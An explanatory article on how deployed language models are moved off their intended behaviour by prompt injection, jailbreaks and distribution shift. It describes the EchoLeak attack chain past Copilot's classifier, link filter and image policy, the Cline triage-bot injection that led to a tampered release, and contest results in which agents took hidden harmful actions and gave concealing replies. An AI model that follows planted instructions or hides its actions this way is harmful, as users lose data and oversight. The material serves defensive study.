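# Prompt injection, jailbreaks and distribution shift: how deployed language models are moved away from intended behaviour

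## Three ways a deployed language model leaves its intended behaviour

Before release, developers train language models to be helpful within limits, so that a model declines, for example, to assist with fraud or weapons. A deployed model can depart from this intended behaviour in three ways. In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce something it was trained to refuse. Under distribution shift, the input differs from what developers trained and tested the model on, and the model behaves differently than it did in testing, even though no one is attacking it.

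The consequences depend on what the model can do. A chatbot that goes wrong gives a bad answer. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a browser or a command line, so when it goes wrong it can send a company's files to the wrong person.

### One sequence of tokens

In a hypothetical example, a user named Ana asks an email assistant what a supplier wants. The software around the model builds a request that starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Here they tell the model to summarise and draft, and to send mail only when the user asks. Ana's question follows. The model calls the mail tool, and the software fetches the supplier's email and adds its text to the request as a tool result. If the product also searches company files, the software adds the passages it retrieves. The model then processes the whole request and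 writes its summary.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) identify up to three parties to an exchange of this kind: the builder of the application, its user, and third parties whose text arrives through search results and other tools. Software combines all their messages into a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), which the model receives through one input. The software also inserts special tokens to mark where each party's text begins.

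These markers are conventions. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, describes two chat models that were built from the same base model but use different markers. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

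A role marker is therefore a cue the model learned to interpret from examples, and it enforces nothing. An operating system can deny a program access to a file regardless of what the program contains, but no comparable control prevents the supplier's email from influencing the assistant's next action. As *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains, no cryptographic barrier separates instructions from data inside the request, so which of two conflicting instructions the model follows depends on what it learned in training.

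Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that role markers can have little effect on which role a model internally assigns to text. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on identical passages wrapped in different role markers, so that the probes could pick up only the effect of the markers. They then applied the probes to a short gardening conversation processed by the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. For passages in the style of the model's private reasoning, the probes assigned an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was marked as user text. These figures come from one conversation and one model, but the researchers found the same pattern in larger tests on other models.

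### Whose intentions

Several parties have intentions for the email assistant. Its developer wants it to remain an email assistant, and Ana wants it to deal with her mail. The public, including anyone who might receive its messages, has an interest in it refusing to help with fraud. The company that trains the model acts on that public interest, and on its own, through safety training, which follows the initial, general training and teaches the model what to refuse and whose instructions to follow.

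According to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes what Anthropic intends for its Claude models, Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models and the users of their products can all instruct Claude. The person who wrote an email that Claude processes cannot, but Claude should still give weight to that person's interests.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) turns a similar idea into a ranking. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, and neither developers nor users can override them. Developer instructions outrank the user's. Tool results and text quoted in a message have no authority. An instruction in an email counts only if a party with authority delegates some of it to the email, as Ana would by asking the assistant to carry out the steps her accountant listed. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found broadly the same order in several vendors' documents in *SoK*, a survey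 of prompt injection. They caution that this order is not a standard, since vendors differ on points such as the rank of the model's own earlier replies.

A ranking of this kind is called an instruction hierarchy once a model has been trained to follow it. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated one way to do this training on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that is now outdated. To train the model on compatible instructions, they split a compound request into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to respond as if it had received the request whole. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, they trained the model to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction had never appeared. They treated every instruction in a web page as a conflict. They did not extend this rule to all lower-ranked instructions, because a model that ignored them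 all would resist injection but be of little use to anyone giving it instructions.

Providers now do this deliberately, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that ordinary chat data has the same effect. Replies in recorded conversations nearly always comply with the system prompt, so a model trained on them learns to comply even if nobody intended to teach it. The result is a strong tendency, and providers describe it that way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the specification a target, usually up to three months ahead of how the company's models behave.

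### Three failures in one mailbox

Suppose the supplier's email contains instructions for AI assistants to forward recent invoices to an outside address. Ana asked only for a summary. If the assistant forwards the invoices, the sender gets them and Ana's employer bears the loss. These instructions are a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. A prompt injection is indirect when it arrives in untrusted content, meaning text or images from someone other than the developer or user. The indirect form matters most for agents, and "prompt injection" without a qualifier refers to it from here on.

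Now suppose that Ana herself is the attacker. She asks the assistant for a message that impersonates a bank, and it refuses. She disguises the request, and eventually the assistant writes the message. Her disguised request is a jailbreak, an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. The harm falls mainly on the people who receive the message. Some jailbreaks work for a single request, while a universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden requests in a domain, so an attacker doesn't have to find a new one for each question.

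In the last case, no one intends harm. The developer tested the assistant on short threads in English. Ana's firm acquires a business in Manila, and she asks for a summary of a two-hundred-message thread in a mix of English and Tagalog. The assistant reports a withdrawn offer as current, and Ana accepts it. The failure comes from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. OpenAI acknowledges that no training process can cover every context that arises once a product has many users.

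| | Who supplies the input | Who is harmed | Does anyone intend the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (indirect) | An outsider, through content the model processes | Usually the user or the user's organisation | Yes, the outsider |
| Jailbreak | The user | Usually other people, sometimes the user | Yes, the user |
| Distribution shift | Anyone, in the course of ordinary use | Whoever relies on the output | No |

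The name "prompt injection" caught on in September 2022, after Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which text submitted for translation redirected the model. Developers were then building applications by joining their own instructions and the user's text into one string. Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as part of a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, and Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. The company Preamble had reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022, before Willison's post, under the name "command injection",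 according to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026).

In the first examples of prompt injection, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, the attacker plants text where an application is likely to retrieve it, without touching the application itself. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools, among other systems, and argued that for a model with access to retrieval, processing an untrusted document resembles running a stranger's program. Developers guard against direct injection to protect the product from its users, but with indirect injection the user is the likely victim.

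### Where the categories overlap

The table describes typical cases, and real ones often fit more than one row. The best-known confusion is between jailbreaks and direct prompt injection, because the user supplies the input in both. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using one term for the other. By his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an injection requires a developer's trusted text joined to someone else's untrusted text, while a jailbreak attacks the safety behaviour built into the model. Damianakis and Psounis take much the same position, defining jailbreaks by their goal and injections by how they work. If Ana gets the assistant to recite its confidential system prompt, she has broken the developer's rule and committed a direct injection, even if no safety training failed. If she gets a model with no system prompt to write the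 fraudulent bank message, that is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no developer text to inject into.

A single attack can also be both an injection and a jailbreak. The supplier's email might induce the assistant to write the fraudulent message and send it to Ana's contacts. This is an injection because the instructions arrive in the email, and a jailbreak because the message is something the model should have refused to write for anyone.

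Sometimes the user pastes an injected instruction into the chat by accident. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who pastes in an article and asks for a summary, without noticing that a line at the end asks for a search of the user's private mail. The line is in the user's own message, where instructions normally have authority. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, mention the odd line and ask whether the user meant it.

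Whether an instruction is an attack depends on its context as well as its wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document that asks its reader to send a completed report to a certain address. That request is a legitimate command if the user has told the agent to do what the document asks, but it is part of the content if the user wants a summary. Trust in the source also matters, since a request for details of a share offering may be routine from a colleague but an attack from an outsider. A filter that examines the sentence without the user's task and the system's policy therefore lacks the information it needs. Something very like an injection can also happen without an attacker, when an assistant acts on an instruction that an innocent author wrote for human readers.

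Distribution shift overlaps with both kinds of attack. A disguised request may succeed because it looks unlike anything in the safety training data, in which case the attacker has exploited a distribution shift. A harmful request in a language that is rare in that data could come from a determined attacker or from someone who simply speaks that language.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

The difference between accident and attack has a simple mathematical form. Let ℓ(x) be the probability that the model's response to input x is a failure. It is a probability because models normally choose their output partly at random, so the same input can fail on one occasion and not on another. Ordinary testing draws inputs from some distribution P, such as a sample of office email, and estimates the average loss:

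R(P) = Σ P(x) · ℓ(x), summed over all inputs x.

Distribution shift replaces P with another distribution Q, and the loss in use becomes R(Q). In an invented example, the assistant fails on 0.2% of the email in the developer's tests. In Ana's firm, 30% of the mail now consists of long bilingual threads, on which it fails 10% of the time. Her average loss is 0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 3.1%, some fifteen times the rate in the tests. This increase is serious but limited. If P and Q never differ by more than δ in the probability they give to any set of inputs, the average loss cannot change by more than δ. A developer who knows roughly how the new mail differs from the old can therefore estimate how high the loss might go.

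An attacker does not draw from a distribution. Whoever writes the supplier's email picks, from the set A of texts they are able to send, the one most likely to work:

W(A) = max ℓ(x), over all x in A.

If one text in A makes the assistant fail 60% of the time, the attacker can send that text, however rare it is in ordinary mail. A test set of office email will almost certainly not contain it, so R(P) can be close to zero while W(A) is 60%. In terms of distribution shift, the attacker chooses Q and can put all of its probability on one input.

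Damianakis and Psounis formalise the attacker's problem for a language model. The input is a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data. The attacker inserts a text x, k tokens long, into u for a direct injection or into d for an indirect one. A judge, a fixed yes-or-no test, determines whether the response R achieves the attacker's objective O. The attacker looks for the x that maximises the probability of a yes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens, too many for any tester or attacker to try them all. The worst input found in any experiment therefore gives only a lower bound on W(A).

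### Attack success rates

Researchers report the outcome of such searches as an attack success rate. Most of these figures come from red-teaming, which is attacking a system with permission to find its failures. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate within k attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds, where a scenario is one combination of task, system and objective.

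The success rate per attempt and the rate within k attempts can differ widely. If every attempt independently has the same chance p of success, the rate within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1%, that is about 10% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. But attempts are seldom independent. Suppose an attack always succeeds in one of a hundred scenarios and never in the other ninety-nine. Averaged over the scenarios, the rate per attempt is again 1%, and it is still 1% within a hundred attempts at each. The per-attempt rate alone cannot distinguish these two systems, although a persistent attacker would succeed far more often against the first. The per-attempt rate is roughly right for an attacker who sends Ana a single email, while the rate within k is closer for one who can write to her every day.

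The choice of attack texts matters at least as much as how results are counted. A static attack is a fixed text written before the defence under test was known. Most benchmarks consist of static attacks because they are easy to rerun and make models easy to compare. However, a static benchmark measures only the average result over its own list of attacks, which may be narrow. Chang and colleagues classified the contents of nine prompt injection benchmarks along nine dimensions, such as whether the user can see the injected text and whether it takes effect only under some condition. Most of the benchmarks covered a small part of the possible range. Even pooled, the nine had no test case for 13% of the pairwise combinations of categories. A defence can therefore score well on thousands of samples that are variations on a few kinds of attack.

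In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text in response to how the defended system behaves. The measured success rate comes closer to W(A) than a static benchmark's does, because the attacker searches for the maximum while the benchmark samples from a list. Adaptive attacks are also closer to what a deployed product faces, since a real attacker whose first email fails can write another. Their results are harder to compare because they depend on the attacker's skill, the number of tries and what the attacker can observe between them. A low adaptive success rate is still much better evidence of security than a low static one, but it holds only for the attackers who took part and the effort they spent. A more capable attacker may find an attack they missed.

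## Two injections into products in use: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Cline

Microsoft 365 Copilot is close to a commercial version of Ana's email assistant. It works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Copilot, reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the emails, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats that the employee may open, and adds what it finds to the model's request alongside the question. Outsiders cannot ask Copilot questions, but they can send an employee an email, which becomes part of the material Copilot searches.

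### EchoLeak: one email to an employee

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security startup Aim Security, used that opening to extract internal data. They named the attack EchoLeak, and the flaw behind it later received the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it worked. The attacker sends one email that contains instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, the search retrieves the email together with internal documents. As the email instructs, the model picks out the most sensitive information in the request and puts it inside a web address in its answer. The employee's browser contacts that address, which delivers the information to the attacker.

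Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. It still depended on the employee using Copilot and on the search retrieving the attack email. The researchers wrote the email to match questions on a range of topics. Ravia reports that this was enough for their demonstration, but doesn't say how often it worked. Anything in the request was at risk, including earlier turns of the conversation and every document or message the search had retrieved.

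The attack had to get past four safeguards. The first was a safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and can block an exchange. Microsoft's classifier checked incoming text for injections before it reached Copilot's main model. The EchoLeak email never mentioned an AI and was phrased as a request to its human recipient, so the classifier let it through. Such injections are hard to detect, as Chang and colleagues describe, because a request to compile some information is normal in office mail. Ravia adds that injections vary enormously in topic, tone and language, and that developers have few good collections of real ones for training a classifier.

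The second safeguard removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the employee saw them, but it recognised only some of the ways to write a link. An unrecognised link gave Aim Labs an attack that needed one click. To remove the need for a click, the researchers had the model include an image, since browsers load images automatically. A third safeguard, the page's content security policy, blocked the image because the policy lists the sites from which a browser may load material, and the attacker's site wasn't listed. The list did include several of Microsoft's own services, and one of them would fetch an outside address on request, so the data could leave through that service.

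The last safeguard was Copilot's citation of the documents behind an answer, which would have pointed the employee to the email, but the email's instructions suppressed it. Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

Of the four, only the classifier was designed to recognise an injection. The link filter and the image policy are ordinary web defences, and they failed for ordinary reasons. The filter missed an unfamiliar link format, and the policy allowed requests to a trusted site that forwarded them. Access control did not fail, because Copilot was acting for the employee and opened only files that the employee was entitled to open. Aim Labs proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where text from an untrusted source makes a model draw on trusted data without the user's consent.

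### Repair, severity and harm

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw, which Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, considered very long for a problem of this kind, according to Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025, found further problems in May and finished the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss attributed part of the delay to the vulnerability's novelty, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Aim Labs held back its findings until 11 June.

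Reddy and Gujral describe two of Microsoft's changes. Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options that keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. The second change makes Copilot less useful, since an assistant that can't see outside mail can't tell Ana what her supplier wants. Neither change makes the model better at disregarding instructions in an email.

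Public databases list different severity scores for the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 9.3 out of 10, which is critical. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives 7.5, which is high, and attributes that score to the US National Vulnerability Database. The lower score is based on a severe loss of confidentiality, with no alteration of data or interruption of service.

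Nobody has reported an actual theft. Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the problem before it affected any customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in its assessment of 14 June 2025 (reproduced in GCVE, 2025), but judged that attackers could automate the attack and that the technical impact would be total. Microsoft's statement is the main evidence that no theft occurred, because the company was best placed to search its own records and victims would have noticed almost nothing.

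Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI system in production, but the attack was a demonstration, and Greshake and colleagues had already demonstrated injections against Bing Chat in 2023. Ravia makes the narrower, more defensible claim that earlier attacks of this kind either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could extract only very restricted data, and that EchoLeak had neither limitation. Gruss worried that agents from other companies had the same weakness. That was plausible, but Aim Security sells protection for such agents and had demonstrated EchoLeak only on Copilot.

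### Cline: the title of a public bug report

Eight months after Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an unknown party released an altered version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, to its users, apparently after a prompt injection. Cline had passed five million installations by its maker's count. Developers use it as an extension to their code editor or as a command-line program, which they download from npm, a public registry of software packages. Cline's maintainers work on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a public bug report or request.

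On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a bot that used Anthropic's Claude to sort new issues and write first replies. The software copied each issue's title into the bot's instructions, even when a stranger had written it. The bot could also run commands on the temporary machine that GitHub started for each job. In its post-mortem, Cline (2026) conceded that this combination was equivalent to giving every GitHub user command-line access.

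Security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the flaw in late December and later described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). Khan tested it on a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind the bot, carried out the injected instruction in every attempt. Khan doesn't say how many attempts there were.

The bot had permission to read Cline's code and edit issues, but not to change the code or publish anything. However, it shared a cache of reusable files with the repository's other automated jobs, so an attacker who could run commands through the bot could replace files in the cache. The job that built Cline's nightly test version would load those files on its next run, and it had access to the credentials for publishing Cline. Khan found that the credentials for test versions also worked for regular releases.

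Khan and Cline agree on how this chain would work, but it is less certain that the attacker followed it. Between 31 January and 3 February 2026, the nightly job failed several times in a way that Khan associates with a tampered cache. Khan called the bot "the most obvious path" for whoever was responsible but did not claim proof.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) provides more evidence. In a public archive of GitHub activity, Bargury found an issue that an unknown account had opened on Cline's real repository on 28 January and closed about five minutes later. Its title contained an injection that closely matched Khan's test material, which was publicly visible in Khan's copy of the repository. Bargury concludes with high confidence that this account stole the publishing credentials through the bot. The timing and method fit, but the script that the injection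 was supposed to run had disappeared by the time Bargury looked for it, and none of the three reports includes a log of the bot running it. Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker could have done through the bot but does not trace what this attacker did.

### The unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and followed up several times but got no substantive answer. After Khan published it on 9 February, Cline removed the bot within half an hour and began to replace its credentials. It deleted the wrong npm token (a string of characters that works like a password for software), so the exposed one remained valid. Cline had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not display the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working credentials. Khan passed the message on, and Cline replied that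 it had revoked everything.

On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It differed from the previous version only by an added step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. An audit of its other releases found no further tampering, and the editor extensions, which account for most of the potential damage Khan had warned about, were unaffected.

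Neither Cline nor Khan says how many people installed the altered version. The commonly cited figure of about 4,000 is a number of downloads, which *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) attributes to the security company StepSecurity. The number of people affected may be lower, because automated systems also download packages and one person can download the same package several times. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so at least some people were affected.

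Cline described the impact as low because it found no malicious code and no theft of user data. Bargury reasonably objects to the low severity rating. Users received a harmless program only because the intruder chose one, and the intruder could have used the same token to distribute software that steals passwords. Bargury suspects the intruder was a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point, partly because the same account had probed a repository that another company had set up for security testing.

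Cline has since dropped the AI triage bot and limited any future automation of this kind to read-only access without a command line. Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the shared cache. Releases to npm no longer depend on a long-lived token, and each one carries a cryptographic record of the source code and the job that produced it. Cline also now tests whether revoked credentials have stopped working.

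### What each agent could reach

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Cline's triage bot |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the attack | Researchers, as a demonstration | An unknown party, against the real product |
| Where the injected text was | An email to an employee | The title of a public issue, according to Bargury |
| What the agent could reach | The employee's mail, files and chats | A command line, and a cache shared with the release job |
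| Type of damage | Theft of data | Tampering with software |
| Known harm | None | About 4,000 downloads of an altered release |
| Time from private report to repair | About five months | 39 days until Cline removed the bot, 47 until it revoked the npm token |

Copilot had access to a lot of data but could take few actions. It could not send email by itself, so Aim Labs had to get data out through the software that displayed its answers, and most of the attack's ingenuity went into finding a way to do that. Cline's triage bot had access to almost nothing worth stealing, but it could run commands, so how far an attacker could get depended on what was connected to the machine it ran on. In both cases the agent's formal permissions understated what an attacker could do with it. For example, a developer who reviewed only the triage bot's settings would have found read access to code that was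 already public.

Human supervision would have helped little in either case. The Copilot user would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image, and the triage bot started automatically whenever someone opened an issue.

Both companies responded mainly by removing access or blocking a route for data to leave, which works whether or not the model can recognise an injection. Some researchers design agents this way from the start. Reddy and Gujral also recommend this approach, along with wrapping outside text in special tags and instructing the model never to obey anything between them. Ye and colleagues found that role markers have a weak effect, which is a reason not to rely on tags alone.

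### Injections in the wild

Most figures on how often real attacks happen come from security companies, which can observe their customers' traffic and also sell protection against the attacks they find. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* divides the malicious prompts the company's products detected into short and long ones. It reports that the detection rate for short prompts stayed roughly stable in early 2026, while the rate for long ones rose about fivefold between March and May, reaching close to 1% of observed prompts. Injections in web pages and documents tend to arrive inside long blocks of text, so the company considers the rise consistent with more indirect injection.

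The same research supplies part of another possible explanation. As businesses adopted agents, prompts came to include more web pages, documents and tool output. A filter that examines more text of this kind will probably flag more of it, even if attackers haven't changed their behaviour. Among attacks that the company reviewed in late 2025, the most common goal was to extract the system prompt. That can help an attacker prepare a more harmful attack, but it is much less serious than stealing a company's files.

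Surveys of the web avoid some of these problems because they count planted text directly. One study cited by Check Point Research scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 injections, or one for every 78,000 addresses. About 70% were in parts of the page that visitors never see. Some were meant to make an AI system malfunction, and others promoted a product or company. Those responsible included marketers, publishers and criminals. Check Point also cites research that verified ten cases aimed at fraud, destruction of data or theft of access keys. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google ran a similar search on a collection of two to three billion crawled pages a month, concentrating on static pages such as blogs, forums and comment sections. Crawls of public pages cannot find injections in private emails, the route EchoLeak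 used.

Criminal interest is growing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Another security company, Proofpoint, describes an earlier case in which a scam page included text meant to get it past an AI advertisement reviewer. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company has also seen injection tools for sale on criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint calls the tools experimental. The advertisements are evidence that sellers expect buyers, but little evidence that the tools work.

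The evidence of real use is more direct for jailbreaks, because AI companies can see what their users do. Check Point Research reports that criminals mostly use jailbroken commercial models. Single-prompt jailbreaks don't last long, because AI companies patch them and ban the accounts. Some attackers therefore put the jailbreak in a configuration file that a coding agent loads at the start of every session. According to Check Point, an intruder who breached several Mexican government agencies did this and did not need a new jailbreak for later sessions.

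Researchers keep finding new flaws in agents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four attacks that research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. In one of them, Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could trigger tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, including ones that read the user's email, documents and calendar, because Claude for Chrome did not check whether a click came from a person. This is a conventional software flaw and involves no injected text, although its consequences resemble EchoLeak's. Check Point Research describes a controlled test of an injection in which a single calendar invitation led Perplexity's Comet browser to give up a user's saved passwords. Such findings show that an attack on a particular product is possible, but not how often anyone outside the research team has tried it.

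### Why detections are not successes

A planted instruction does harm only if an agent retrieves it, the model follows it, and the agent has access to something valuable and a way to send it out or change it. Web surveys count planted instructions whether or not an agent ever retrieves them. Security products count the injections they recognised, and often those they blocked. Controlled tests measure how often models follow an injection, but those rates can't be multiplied by a count of web pages to estimate harm, because nobody knows how many agents visit the pages or what those agents can do.

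False alarms also complicate the detection rate when real attacks are rare. In an invented example, a filter checks a million long prompts, of which 100 contain an injection. It catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless prompts, or about 5,000. The detection rate is about 0.5% of all prompts, but fewer than 2% of the detections are real attacks. If the filter were slightly more sensitive and flagged 1% of the harmless prompts, detections would nearly double with no change in the number of attacks.

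Counts can also be too low, and they especially miss the most successful attacks. Microsoft's classifier passed the EchoLeak email, so a count of the classifier's detections would have missed it. The issue Bargury found was open on Cline's repository for about five minutes. A survey of the web would have recorded it as one injection at most.

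## The public competition to hijack 13 AI agents

Researchers invite people to attack agents under controlled conditions to measure how often an injection works once an agent processes it. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a month-long contest that drew 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 succeeded. Several of the same researchers then ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a contest devoted to indirect injections. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against agents built on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, hosted the contest for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government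 body that tests AI systems, and several AI companies sponsored it.

### A harmful action and a harmless answer

Each of the Arena's 41 scenarios starts partway through a conversation, with an agent already working on a user's request. The participant tries to make the agent take a particular harmful action by writing text for one marked place in the content the agent receives next, such as a product review, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. The harmful actions resemble the agent's ordinary work. In 18 scenarios the agent uses tools for tasks such as email, shopping or home automation. In 15 it works on a software project, and in 8 it uses screenshots to operate a graphical interface with a mouse and keyboard.

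In one scenario, which could have happened in Ana's mailbox, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant writes part of a fake marketing email in the inbox. The participant's goal is to make the assistant mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

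In 32 scenarios, an attack had to pass both an action check and an answer check. Seven others used only the action check, and two used only the answer check. For the action check, a program compared what the agent did with the target action. For the answer check, a language model graded the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. These always included whether the reply concealed the injection and the harmful action, and some scenarios also required a false explanation. Dziemian and colleagues added the answer check because users tend to read the final reply and not the long log of actions behind it. EchoLeak relied on the same habit when its email suppressed the citation that would have exposed the attack.

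The answer check lowered the measured rates considerably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed the check. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in no more than 3% of attempts, and only 24% of those passed. In the rest, the agent had still taken the harmful action, but its reply may have mentioned the injected instruction, or may only have lacked a convincing excuse for following it.

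### Results by model and setting

With both checks applied, some attacks succeeded against every model, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a rate of 4.8%.

These rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try a text on an agent and see the response before deciding whether to submit the text for judging. They submitted about 67,600 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues instead divide the successes by all attempts, including those never submitted, which gives a much lower rate. Their rate is a reasonable measure of how much work attackers had to do against each model.

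Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. (The researchers excluded the other four scenarios, which belonged to a pilot round.) Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or some 320 per scenario if participants had spread them evenly. If each of those attempts had independently had the average 0.5% chance of success, participants would have beaten it in about 30 scenarios. The successes were concentrated in far fewer, so unless participants neglected the other 24, the scenarios varied widely in difficulty.

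Agents that used tools failed most often, in 4.82% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. The order differed for some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed in 16.2% of computer-use attempts and 8.9% of tool-use attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because their scenarios came from real coding sessions, which may resemble the material used in safety training. If so, tests with simulated tools exaggerate how often agents fail in ordinary use. The contest can't confirm this, because the harmful actions and the attackers' effort also differed between settings.

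For every model, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, concludes that more effort always produced more successful attacks. The steady rise is good evidence that participants had not run out of attacks that worked, but weaker evidence that they kept finding new weaknesses. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could succeed again by slightly changing the text. For several models, successes began to rise faster partway through, possibly because someone had found an approach that others could reuse.

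More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between models. With so few models, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about 30% of the time even if the two were unrelated. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models resisted attacks better. The researchers conclude that how a developer trains its models matters more than their general capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*,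 it argues that such comparisons can help users decide which model to build an agent on.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the contest, the researchers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. They reran these attacks on the 13 models and two others, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that cannot process images. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Practically none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5, although 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models.

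Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack which overcomes strong safety training exploits a deeper weakness in how models follow instructions, one that other models share. But the 44 attacks come from the minority of scenarios in which Opus 4.5 failed at all, so they may also have transferred because any model is likely to fail in those scenarios. Participants could also adapt a text that had worked on one model for use on another, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated the transfer rates. Still, a company can't assume that attackers need to study its particular model to hijack an agent built on it.

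Gray Swan also used the transfer results to decide what it could safely publish. It released 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had not worked on any of the closed models. AI companies received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, while CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute received the full data.

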